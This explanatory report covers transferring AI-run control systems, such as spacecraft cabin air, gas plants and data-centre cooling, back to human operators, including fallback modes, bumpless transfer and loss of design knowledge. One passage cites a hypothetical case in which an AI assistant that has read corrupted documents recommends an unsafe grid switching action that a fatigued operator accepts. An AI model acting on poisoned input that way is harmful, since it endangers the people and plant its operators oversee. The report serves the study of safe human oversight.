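# Handing AI-managed critical infrastructure over to human operators

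## Control systems and the ways AI builds or runs them

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and facilities that other things depend on, such as power stations, waterworks, gas processing, the ventilation of large buildings, and the systems that keep the air breathable in a spacecraft or submarine. Automatic controllers run nearly all of it from moment to moment, while people watch, adjust and repair it. AI systems now write control programs, which engineers used to write, and in some plants a trained model makes operating decisions that operators used to make. A handover is the planned transfer of such a system to people who must then be able to operate, repair and change it. The difficulty of a handover depends a good deal on which of these jobs the AI was doing.

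### The cabin air system

Picture a closed cabin with a crew inside. The crew use up oxygen and give off carbon dioxide and heat, and the equipment has to make good the difference. Zhang, Li and Wang (2017), in *Pattern Recognition of Momentary Mental Workload*, put six volunteers in charge of a simulated cabin of this kind, using software called aCAMS (Automation-enhanced Cabin Air Management System). Call the whole thing the cabin air system. It has to keep four quantities inside these ranges:

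| Quantity | Target range |
| --- | --- |
| Oxygen | 19.6–20.0% |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.2–0.6% |
| Pressure | 990–1025 mbar |
| Temperature | 19.5–22.0 °C |

Start with temperature. A sensor reads 21.6 °C. The controller compares that reading with its setpoint, the value it has to hold, say 21 °C, and sends a command to the cooler. The air cools, the sensor reads again, and the new reading changes the next command. That circle is a feedback loop. A household thermostat is the crudest version, since it can only switch a heater on or off. Industry widely uses a finer one, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, describes as a sum of three terms:

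command = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the gap between the setpoint and the reading. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the controller by choosing the three weights, and a bad choice can make the temperature swing back and forth or settle too slowly. Someone who takes over the cabin can quickly read the weights off the screen and still not know why they were chosen.

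The computer doing this arithmetic is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial machine that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The control logic is the set of rules in the program that turn sensor readings into commands to pumps, valves, fans and heaters. Some of these rules are interlocks, which block or force an action to prevent harm, overriding the rest of the control logic. An interlock in the cabin might hold the oxygen valve shut whenever pressure exceeds 1025 mbar, even if oxygen has fallen to 19.5% and the oxygen loop would otherwise open the valve.

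The four loops disturb one another. Adding oxygen, for example, also raises the pressure. A supervisory layer has to resolve these conflicts. This is software above the local controllers that chooses setpoints and operating modes, for instance by adjusting the oxygen setpoint before the crew exercises. Jones thinks this kind of control suits small, rapid adjustments, and he leaves major configuration changes to the crew.

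People can do all of this by hand, within limits. Zhang and colleagues gave their volunteers about 12 hours of training and then had them control two, three or four of the quantities manually. With two in manual control, the four quantities were in range 96% of the time on average. With all four in manual control, the average was 86%, and it fell to 57% when the experimenters also made the actuators more sensitive. The volunteers were six male graduate students working in five-minute blocks, with the harder blocks always later in the session, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a trained crew would perform. Still, it is believable that performance drops as people control more by hand, and this matters for any plan that has them take over all the loops at once.

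### How life support came to be automated

Engineers wanted automatic life support from the start. A 1966 General Dynamics study, cited by Jones, planned automatic control of pressure, temperature, oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, with people handling start-up, shutdown, maintenance and manual override. That same year, engineers tested a recycling system with people inside a closed chamber. The system's processes were not coordinated, but little coordination was needed because the chamber held enough air to act as a buffer. A 1970 design detected faults automatically, but people had to locate them by taking measurements by hand.

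Plans grew more ambitious during the 1980s, when NASA and its contractors expected Space Station Freedom to have a hierarchy of controllers, with expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) diagnosing faults. Freedom lost much of its scope in 1991, and the International Space Station took over its life-support subsystems. The new station was also supposed to have supervisory control, but NASA dropped the idea during design work in the early 1990s. Jones calls the idea "infeasible" in one place and "inadvisable" in another.

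He gives no engineering grounds for either word, so the reason has to be inferred from other documents. Dewberry, a researcher on the Freedom automation project, warned in 1990 that complete automation might not be feasible because it would require changes to the fundamental processes and control strategies. A year later he described the planned controls as heavily monitored but basically open loop, meaning that they mostly followed a schedule and did not correct themselves from sensor readings. In 2003 Boulanger and Jones argued that simple low-level control was adequate and that advanced control added complexity without a clear gain in reliability. In 2006 NASA deleted automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery from the specification of the water recovery system because it was too difficult to implement. Jones's own broader explanation is economic. Only one such system has been in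 orbit, while there are about a billion cars, so cars got the decades of redesign. This evidence is consistent with the decision of the early 1990s but does not document it, and the 2003 argument is not independent evidence because Jones helped make it.

As of 2019, the station still had conventional controllers for its individual processes and no supervisory AI. Its operating record therefore covers life with modest automation and a lot of maintenance, but no case in which people had to manage without an AI that used to control the air.

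*Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues) describes software that managed oxygen and carbon dioxide during a 1997 ground test at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Four people lived in a sealed habitat for 91 days, and a separate chamber of wheat supplied oxygen for one of them. A planning program worked out the control tasks, a second program broke them into steps, and a third carried out the steps and checked their effects. Earlier tests had needed two eight-hour console shifts a day, but this one typically needed six to eight hours of supervision a week, plus extra time for harvests and for burning waste. A related system then ran water recovery for a year, operating 98.75% of the time, and one engineer checked it three or four times a day.

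People still calibrated sensors, retuned the control strategies and cleared microbial clogs by hand. They also suspended parts of the automation when it could hurt someone. For example, no carbon dioxide went into the plant chamber while people were inside, a rule they enforced by procedure rather than with an interlock. Schreckenghost and colleagues already worried that engineers who rarely intervene might lose the skill to deal with anomalies. But people had written this software, and its developers helped run it, so the tests do not show how operators unfamiliar with it would have managed.

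Learned control appeared in life-support research at about the same time, but only in simulation. Jones reports that a 2004 controller by Klein and colleagues, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), beat an expert's design. It did this partly by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulated system and finding non-obvious strategies. These strategies helped performance, but an operator who had to take over would find them awkward to continue by hand.

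### What is left when the AI goes

Suppose first that an AI writes the cabin's PLC program, engineers test and load it, and the AI takes no further part. Withdrawing the AI then leaves the fans, interlocks, screens and valves working as before, but operators can no longer consult the program's author. If the program starts a second fan at 0.5% carbon dioxide, there may be nobody who can say whether 0.55% would also have been safe. The program may also contain faults that earlier checks missed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *PLCWorld* that AI-written PLC programs still failed in simulated plants after passing such checks.

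A learned model may instead run the cabin itself, continuously reading the sensors and issuing setpoints or commands. If it issues only setpoints, the local control loops keep working after it is removed and can hold the last values or a safe default. People then have to choose the setpoints as the crew and their workload change. If the model commands the valves directly, removing it breaks the feedback loop, and somebody must work the valves by hand unless the designers kept a conventional controller in place. A simpler way of running the cabin without the AI, such as that controller, is called a fallback mode. Having a fallback mode that someone has used recently probably matters more here than anything people could learn about the model.

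An AI may also both build the control system and run it, changing the logic while the cabin is in use. When the AI is removed, the crew is left with whatever version was running that day. The manuals may describe an older version, and the crew may have trained on one older still, so they must first find out what the controllers are now doing. They also no longer have the AI to maintain the system. If it had been quietly compensating for a drifting oxygen sensor or a clogging filter, the last version will suit the cabin a little less each week.

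### Where AI builds or runs plant in 2026

The clearest industrial deployment of a learned model is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal, the stage that strips unwanted gases out of natural gas, according to their supplier, Yokogawa (2025). Yokogawa trained the agents on a plant simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system. In initial results from an evaluation that was still under way, it reports 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions by operators. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the plant's own safety and interlock functions stayed intact, so operators who lost the agents would still have that protection. Neither account describes operators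 running the unit without the agents since they were introduced. Yokogawa has meanwhile made the technique part of a product, CENTUM R7.02, a plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (Yokogawa, 2026) gives its sales date as 19 November 2026.

Cooling is the other area with systems in service, although both accounts cited here come from vendors describing their own products. Rockwell Automation (2026) reports that software by its partner Actemium selects and applies combinations of compressors, condensers and evaporators at a maker of frozen chips, improving energy efficiency by 17%. Phaidra (2026) says that its learned agent, which sends setpoints to data-centre liquid cooling, has passed live tests and that one operator is now rolling it out across its sites.

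Other projects have not handed control to the AI. At Evonik's chemical sites in Marl and Antwerp, models recommend operating conditions, which operators review before making any changes themselves, so if they lost the AI, they would lose its advice but their controls would not change. Automatic transfer of the recommendations to the control system is still in development (Chemical Processing, *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*). Borouge and Honeywell finished a proof of concept for AI-run operations in a working petrochemical plant in Ruwais, but WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports only potential gains. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have announced agents that would recommend or initiate corrective actions (Chemical Processing, *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*).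 *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes an architecture in which agents coordinate data centres, optical networks and energy supply.

*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) reports that field deployments "remain rare". One of the team's two projects uses reinforcement learning to control heating, ventilation and lighting in a university building. Early experiments looked promising in simulation, but the gap between simulation and the real building was larger than the team had expected. They recommend manual overrides and a fallback mode in which conservative fixed rules take over when sensor data deteriorate. They also observe that a facility manager who distrusts the AI will disable it, which amounts to an unplanned withdrawal of the AI. The paper reflects on two Austrian projects and offers no formal measurements. Its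 lessons apply only partly to a small cabin, which has much less air to buffer a mistake. A building's thermal mass gives operators time to respond, and its failures mostly waste energy, reduce comfort or shorten equipment life.

AI that writes control code is further along commercially, but it is harder to tell where the code is used. Siemens sells an agent that writes PLC programs inside its engineering software. Lupa.cz's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent umí nejen radit, ale i samostatně jednat*, a promotional text, mentions pilots at more than a hundred firms in 19 countries, but not how many of the resulting programs run a plant. Rockwell has previewed a rival platform, due for release in early 2027, in which agents propose changes and engineers validate them, according to iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas*. In December Rockwell Automation (2026) demonstrated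 one such agent writing code on site with no outside connection. The controller maker Erqos gave the demonstration closest to life support. As RadioRadar relays it, an agent took 18 minutes to write a control program for reverse-osmosis water treatment along with 31 tests, and the program passed them all on a real controller. However, the sensor signals were simulated, and the agent had written both the program and the tests. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, propose an assistant with tighter limits, which leaves the engineer in control of every step with real-world effects.

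Systems in which AI both builds the controls and stays in place to change them are less common. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* reports that Siemens offers tools for retraining and redeploying models on site using production data. These tools change the model but not necessarily the PLC program around it. The closest match is a control cabinet from the Viennese company Interkey (2026). A technician describes a machine in plain language, and an agent inside the cabinet writes the PLC logic, builds the operator screens, configures the alarms and guides commissioning. The first customer, a maker of industrial freeze dryers, runs it on one production unit and says that commissioning took two weeks instead of twelve. A development partner uses it for the climate control of a sleep pod, which is about as close as any of these products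 comes to the cabin air system. The emergency stop works independently of the AI, and a log records all the AI's actions. But the agent stays in the cabinet after commissioning, so the freeze dryer's operators have not had to manage without it.

A search of news reports and research preprints up to December 2026 found no case in which people took over a complete AI-built control system and then ran, repaired and changed it themselves. The search was narrow and did not include a separate check for AI-written code in life support. Such a handover may have happened without a published account.

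## Transferring authority and transferring the ability to operate

To switch off an AI, a crew member needs a working button and permission to press it. Keeping the cabin air breathable for the next hour also requires either a simpler controller that is ready to take over or somebody who knows how to operate the valves. Nominal control is the authority to stop or overrule the AI, while effective control is the ability to then bring the system to a safe condition in the time available and keep it there.

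### An off switch and what comes after it

According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the EU AI Act requires that people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee high-risk AI, which includes safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply. The paper also describes "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the AI runs by itself under a supervisor who can interrupt it or reclaim control. Such a supervisor certainly has nominal control, but whether they could then run the plant is an empirical question. The paper argues from regulation and earlier literature and does not test any operators.

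Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) treat control authority and response capacity as separate dimensions in *SoK*, a survey of the security risks that AI brings to critical infrastructure. Response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover. They illustrate the framework with a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant has read corrupted documents and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The human operator can refuse but, short of time and tired of alerts, accepts it. A crew member who has to approve every change to the oxygen setpoint but cannot tell a good change from a bad one is in much the same position.

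Pressing the button that takes control from the AI can be dangerous if the AI commands the carbon dioxide remover's valves directly and has no backup. A crew who know this will hesitate, perhaps for too long. If the cabin has a tested fallback mode, even a novice can press the button safely, because the fallback handles most of what the novice can't.

### Takeover, arrival and permanent withdrawal

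In an emergency takeover, the AI fails or someone stops it while the system is running, and whoever is on duty has to keep it running. They cannot choose the moment, and they inherit every valve position and half-finished operation. But they only have to keep the air within limits until the AI comes back or help arrives, and they don't need to change the system's design.

A planned transfer to an arriving crew follows a schedule. A habitat may run for months with nobody inside before people dock and take over part of the work. They can study the logs on the way and postpone the transfer if something looks wrong, as long as their own ship can support them. But they have not been monitoring the habitat, unlike a crew on duty when the AI fails, who at least saw the previous day's readings. Filters, software and setpoints may all have changed in the arriving crew's absence.

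Permanent withdrawal requires a handover in the full sense, because the AI is not coming back. Its supplier may have closed, or the owner may have stopped trusting it. The first day can look exactly like a successful takeover. The trouble comes months later, when somebody has to retune the loops because a replacement sensor behaves differently from the old one or the crew has grown from four to five. People then need the source program, the engineering software and its passwords, and enough understanding to make a change without breaking something else. They also have to train their successors.

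A provision that works well for a takeover can be nearly worthless after a withdrawal. For example, the first habitable module of Gateway, the station NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon, was to use lithium hydroxide to absorb carbon dioxide only during contingencies lasting a few days, according to *Gateway at the Crossroads of Sustainable Lunar Exploration* (Anderson, Fuller and Olansen, 2023). If four people each breathe out a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, absorbing it takes at least 4.4 kg of lithium hydroxide a day. That suits a crew waiting for a repair, but a crew who had permanently lost their main system would be running low on lithium hydroxide within a week.

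### How much time people have

Whether a takeover can work at all depends on a simple inequality:

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(act) < t(harm)

All these times run from the start of the fault, and the time to act includes the wait for the action to take effect. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) uses a closely related measure, time to criticality, which is the time from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects operations if nobody responds. Measured from the start of the fault, this time would also include any period before the first sign.

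Suppose that carbon dioxide removal stops in a 100 m³ cabin with four people inside. Each person produces about 1 kg of the gas a day, which fills about 0.55 m³ at cabin temperature and pressure. Together they add 2.2 m³ a day, which raises the carbon dioxide level by about 0.09 percentage points an hour. If the level starts at 0.4%, it reaches an assumed limit of 2% in 17 to 18 hours.

For about the first two hours, the reading stays inside the target range, which ends at 0.6%. An alarm set at that level would leave about 15 hours, enough time for a crew to read a manual, ask the ground for advice and take the equipment apart. The crew therefore needs knowledge and repair skill much more than speed. The danger is that nobody notices the fault. If it also froze the sensor display at 0.4%, the crew could spend half the available time asleep and the other half working normally. The calculation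 also assumes that fans keep the air mixed, and a smaller cabin would leave less time. In a 20 m³ capsule, the same four people would have about three and a half hours.

In a leak, by contrast, if pressure falls by 10 mbar a minute, it drops from 1013 to 900 mbar in about 11 minutes, or 12 if we account for the outflow slowing as pressure drops. People live comfortably at 900 mbar in mountain towns, so this is a working limit, and the danger lies at lower pressures. An alarm at 990 mbar, the bottom of the target range, sounds after a little over two minutes and leaves about nine minutes before pressure reaches the limit. In that time, a crew searching for the leak by closing hatches one at a time can check three compartments if each test takes three minutes.

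Nine minutes is too short for anyone to work out how an unfamiliar program behaves. The crew need a drill they have practised, hatches they can reach, and preferably valves that close automatically. A pressure controller can also hide a smaller leak for days by topping up the gas. If the AI was doing this and then fails, the pressure starts to fall just as the crew take over, and they will naturally suspect that the handover caused it.

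An arriving crew can often satisfy the inequality by staying in their own ship until they finish the diagnosis. After the AI withdraws permanently, the inequality has to hold for every new fault, including faults that the AI used to correct before anyone saw them.

### Passing control without a jump

Switching from one controller to another can disturb the system even when there is plenty of time. Control engineers call a switch a bumpless transfer if the command to a valve stays the same at the moment of the switch.

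An AI is keeping the cabin at 21.5 °C with the cooling valve 40% open. A conventional controller is in reserve with a setpoint of 21.0 °C. It uses the proportional and integral terms of the PID controller described earlier, with weights of 20% of valve opening per degree and 2% per degree per minute, respectively. The gap between the cabin temperature and the reserve controller's setpoint, counted as positive when the cabin is too warm, is 0.5 °C, so the proportional term is 10%.

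The problem comes from the reserve controller's integral term, which keeps adding up a gap that the controller cannot close because the AI controls the valve. The term grows by 1% a minute and reaches 300% after five hours. When an operator switches over, the controller's output is 310%, so the valve jumps from 40% to fully open. Engineers call this accumulation integral wind-up, and it persists after the switch. Even if the cabin cooled to 20 °C and stayed there, the integral term would take about an hour and a half to shrink enough for the valve to begin closing.

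Output tracking prevents this:

1. While the AI is in charge, the reserve controller continuously receives the actual valve position as well as the temperature.
2. It ignores its own running total and sets the integral term to whatever makes its command match the valve. Here that is 40% minus the proportional 10%, or 30%.
3. At the switch, its command is 10% plus 30%, so the valve stays at 40%.
4. Normal integration then resumes. The valve opens by about 1% a minute at first, and the cabin drifts gently towards 21.0 °C.

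While the automation runs, the operator's manual slider has to follow the valve's position. Otherwise, the valve will jump to the slider's old position as soon as the operator touches it. The automatic controller must likewise track the operator's commands during manual control so that control can pass back smoothly.

A sudden change in valve position at handover is sometimes correct. If the AI has opened an oxygen valve fully by mistake, a smooth transfer would preserve the fault, so the reserve controller should move the valve straight to a known safe position.

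Matching the valve position is only part of the handover. A controller also holds information that affects its next decisions and may not appear on any screen. This hidden state includes timers that stop a pump from restarting too soon, and the current step in a cycle, such as which of two carbon dioxide filters is absorbing and which is being cleaned. It can also include sensor corrections. Suppose the AI has worked out that the oxygen sensor reads 0.3 percentage points too high and has been allowing for it. If the reserve controller uses the raw reading, it will hold the displayed level at 19.8%, in the middle of the target range, while the real level settles at 19.5%, just below the range.

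Plans are harder still to pass on. An AI might bring carbon dioxide down to 0.25% because the crew are about to exercise. An operator who then takes over sees an unusually low reading and may well turn the removal down to save power. A learned controller may store such a plan only as numbers inside its network, which no conventional controller can use. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which information to export, such as active sensor corrections, the current step of each cycle, and changes due in the next few hours, in a form that people and the reserve controller can read. A smooth switch can make a lost plan harder to notice, because it removes the sudden change that might have prompted someone to check.

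### Fallback modes, from reduced AI to working by hand

Designers can arrange the simpler ways of running a system in order, with the AI doing less in each. For the cabin, the order might look like this:

| Mode | What sets the commands | Work left to people | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced AI control | The AI, inside narrower limits or only as an adviser | Approving changes and watching the limits | The AI is unavailable or is itself under suspicion |
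| Fixed rules | A conventional supervisory layer | Watching for conditions that the rules do not cover | Faulty sensors or an unusual situation |
| Fixed setpoints | Local control loops | Choosing each setpoint as the crew's activity changes | A broken loop, or people who do not know suitable values |
| Manual operation | People | Commanding each valve, fan and heater | Fast or unstable processes, or too many loops at once |

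Interlocks should keep working in every mode. People can skip modes. If the AI has started issuing strange commands, narrowing its limits makes little sense, and the system should go straight to fixed rules. If the carbon dioxide sensor has failed, every automatic mode that depends on it fails too, and a crew member with a handheld meter may do better than any of them. A fallback that shares its sensors, network and power supply with the AI protects against fewer faults than the table suggests.

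Manual operation comes last because it requires the most from people, and for some processes it is impossible. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, which people are physically too slow to do. They accept full automation there if the design includes safeguards. The fallback for such a process therefore has to be another automatic controller or an automatic disconnection.

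People may react too slowly to control an unstable process, in which a small error grows if nobody corrects it. In the simplest such process, the error multiplies by about 2.7 every T seconds, and a controller that responds in proportion to the error can stabilise the process only if its total delay is shorter than T. Someone who takes two seconds to see a change and move a lever cannot stabilise a process with a T of one second, however well they understand it. Responding to the rate of change as well can at best double the permitted delay. In magnetic bearings, which hold a spinning shaft in mid-air, errors grow far too quickly for a person to control.

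The cabin's air mostly changes slowly. Carbon dioxide rises by less than a tenth of a point an hour in the example above, and oxygen falls at a similar pace. A person can manage either by checking a gauge now and then. Fan motors, electrical protection and any valve that must shut within seconds need automatic control. Controlling several slow loops at once is still a lot of work, as the aCAMS volunteers found when they had to control all four quantities by hand. A sensible fallback plan would probably leave two or three loops automatic and give the crew the slowest one.

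### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has published an unusually clear description of an exit from AI control. In 2016, its system began recommending settings for fans and other cooling equipment, and data-centre staff decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that these recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. The staff found that carrying them out took too much effort and asked whether they could have the savings without the work. By August 2018, the AI was controlling cooling directly at several sites.

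*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a control loop that runs every five minutes. A program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards actions in which it has low confidence and picks the best combination that meets its safety constraints. The local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

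Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the rules and heuristics already installed on site. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically fails over to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer among their eight safety mechanisms, to prevent sudden changes during a failover, but they do not explain how it works. It is therefore unclear whether the rules track the AI's outputs, as in the example above, or what else is transferred.

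The design gives operators a good chance of real control, mainly because the AI sits above a working conventional system. No shift of operators could make by hand the 288 decisions a day that an AI can make at five-minute intervals, but the on-site rules mean they do not have to. The five-minute interval also implies that local equipment handles anything faster, so removing the AI does not affect the fast control loops.

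The main drawback of leaving AI control is higher energy use. Gamble and Gao report that the AI's improvement over historical performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, within deliberately narrow limits. If the fixed rules perform like the old baseline, they will use about 43% more energy than the AI for the same cooling. That is manageable if the power supply and chillers can handle the extra load. But if the owner has added servers on the strength of the AI's savings, the fallback may no longer be able to cool the plant, so someone would have to recheck it after every expansion.

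Google's operators also learned from the system while it was still an adviser, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy. Once the AI controlled the cooling directly, it found further methods that surprised them, such as using winter conditions to produce colder water. Operators can keep using a method like that after the AI is withdrawn if somebody works out when it is safe and writes it into the rules. Otherwise, if the AI is withdrawn in July, nobody will notice the loss of that method until the first cold month.

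The developers' published account describes the system in its first year and gives no figures for how often operators left AI control, how long the plant ran without it or how temperatures behaved meanwhile. The case is also favourable, because the plant had fixed rules, and people who used them, before it had the AI. If an AI designed a cabin's controls from the start, the crew would have no earlier way of working to return to. The owner would have to build one and make the crew use it regularly, since operators lose skills they do not practise.

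### Habitats that run empty before a crew arrives

NASA has given planned transfer the most thought, because a ship or station far from Earth may have no crew aboard most of the time. Badger's study concerns a ship that takes a crew to Mars and waits in orbit while they work on the surface. The ship stays at Mars for about 500 days. For two to three weeks of that time, the Sun blocks nearly all communication with Earth, and Mars itself blocks it for about an hour of every two-hour orbit.

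She concludes from this that every subsystem must have a time to criticality of at least several hours, so that the crew on the surface can respond once the ship can communicate with them. The cabin leak in the example has a time to criticality of only 11 minutes. The study describes two remedies. Engineers can design the ship so that faults develop more slowly, or they can automate the response, including safing, in which a damaged subsystem gives up some functions to protect more important ones. The International Space Station is a poor model for either, since people on the ground do nearly all its data analysis and the crew take many of the samples and fix many of the leaks.

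Badger points out that "dormant" is a misleading word for such a ship. Most subsystems keep running in their usual mode, and nearly all of them come up to full operation for a short time before the crew return. Life support is the exception, because there is nobody aboard to use up oxygen and give off carbon dioxide. Unless engineers simulate a crew by releasing carbon dioxide, the air system gets its first full test when the crew come aboard. The crew would be wise to keep their own ship ready as a refuge until the readings have held steady for a good while. The study also assumes that software updates will be routine while the ship is empty, so the returning crew may have trained on a version that is no longer running.

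Gateway was to be the place to practise this. According to Anderson and colleagues, its supervisory software, the Vehicle Systems Manager (VSM), would coordinate the modules' own controllers without commanding their equipment directly. Each module would handle faults at the lowest practical level. If nobody was aboard, the VSM would put the station into a safe condition and try to recover as much function as possible. *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) describes a gradual introduction, in which the first version would concentrate on managing faults and a later one would run the station for up to 21 days without help from the ground, even with faults. With a crew on board and controllers watching from Earth, it would move to an advisory role.

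This layered design has clear advantages for an arriving crew. If the crew switched off the VSM, the modules would still have their own controllers, much as Google's data centres keep their local systems. For the VSM's fault model, module suppliers also had to provide information that the crew would need: which faults their equipment could detect, how it would respond and how the effects could spread.

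Badger (2023) explains in *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft* that the architecture uses assume-guarantee contracts, formal statements that a component will behave in a certain way as long as the others meet certain conditions. A crew who replaced the VSM would also have to meet the conditions that it used to meet, and somebody would have to translate those conditions from formal logic into instructions. Badger, Hollaway and Taylor (2020) acknowledge in *When the Eyes Don't Have It* that long periods without people require major changes to the usual ways of designing interaction between operators and automation.

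None of this has flown, and on 24 March 2026 NASA announced that it intended to pause Gateway "in its current form" and focus on a base on the Moon's surface. Space.com's *NASA's lunar Gateway space station is out. Moon bases are in* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said this did not rule out returning to an orbital outpost later. In April NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, which had corrosion throughout its main structure. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports that NASA's inspector general estimated the station could not have been operating before 2032 in any case.

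By August the company was adapting HALO's technology for three uncrewed demonstration missions on the lunar surface, and *NASA's canceled lunar space station tech will help build the Artemis moon base* (Dinner, 2026) described Gateway as cancelled. Europe's habitation module, I-Hab, was to carry the main life-support system. *NASA e Axiom Space cambiano la tuta lunare di Artemis, perché?* (Punto Informatico, 2026) reports that I-Hab's development continues as far as a critical design review, after which the European Space Agency will decide on a new use for the module.

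The fate of the VSM is less clear. Northrop Grumman lists autonomy among the technologies that the demonstration missions will reuse, but Spaceflight Now's report does not mention the VSM. The most recent work on it that a search found is a presentation for a workshop held in the same week as NASA's announcement. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the VSM would respond to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth. Because the schedule left little room for changing the flight software, the team supplied data from which the VSM's planner could assemble complex responses out of simpler ones. Anyone who later took over the station would have to study the data as well as the program to predict what the VSM would do.

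## Understanding a system that no person designed

People who permanently take over a control system will eventually have to change its program, and they may be unable to do so safely even if they can read all of it. The classic explanation comes from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the program and its documents are secondary. He called this knowledge the theory of the program.

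### Naur's argument

Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for instance, one must know that force equals mass times acceleration and also recognise that this law covers pendulums and planets.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when requirements change. Suppose the cabin's program has a mode that removes more carbon dioxide while the crew exercise, and a fifth person is about to arrive. A programmer with the theory sees that a fifth person affects the air much like four people working harder, and extends the existing mode. A programmer without it writes a separate rule for five people, which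 works until all five exercise at once and the new rule and the exercise mode issue conflicting commands.

Naur's argument has four steps:

1. Programs have to change, because the activities they serve change.
2. Sound changes require the theory. Many different edits can produce the behaviour somebody wants, and only a person with the theory can tell which of them fit the design and which are patches that weaken it.
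3. The theory exceeds anything that text can record. It depends on seeing similarities between situations, and nobody can reduce those to rules.
4. New programmers therefore have to learn the theory by working with people who already have it. When the last of those people leave, the program loses its capacity for sound change.

Naur calls this the death of the program. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and could keep the cabin's air breathable for years. Its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can handle intelligently.

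### How far the premises hold

Naur supports the argument with two cases, which he either saw or heard about from people involved. In one, a group of programmers wrote a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. A second group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language, and received the annotated program, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. In several major instances, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and would have ruined its simple structure. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, its original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

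The other case is closer to a control system. A manufacturer sold a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production and adapted it to each customer's sensors and displays. Its fault-finders had worked on the system full time for several years, and they diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated program. The customers' own programmers had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly had problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

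These anecdotes have no comparison group, but they make it believable that changes to a program's structure require the theory. Many other changes don't, such as lowering the cabin's temperature setpoint from 21 °C to 20 °C, which anyone can do. It makes more sense to ask whether people understand enough for their work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem this way, as a gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires.

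The claim that text cannot record the theory is harder to accept. In the compiler case, the documentation discussed at length the facilities that the newcomers ignored. Naur also traces the customers' difficulties to a poor understanding of documents they already had. In both cases people failed to apply an explanation, which doesn't show that nobody could write one. Naur also argues, again drawing on Ryle, that applying a rule takes judgement, and that if this judgement consisted of further rules, applying those would take judgement too, without end. This shows that reading alone is not enough, but people might still acquire the judgement by reading and then practising on the system, without ever meeting its authors. Naur compares learning a program to learning a musical instrument under a teacher, but some people teach themselves to play.

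Naur writes that re-establishing a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but soon afterwards he says only that reviving a program is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. These claims are consistent if he means that the same theory can't be recovered. But a crew don't need the original theory, only one good enough for the changes they have to make. Naur advises throwing the old program away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thinks would cost no more than a revival. A crew could do this only if a fallback mode kept the air breathable while they worked.

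### Fogbank, a process lost and recovered

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, an American submarine-launched nuclear warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed more of it to extend the W76's service life. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The only original facility left was a pilot plant for small test batches. This is a harder case than Naur's, because a program's full text remains after its programmers leave.

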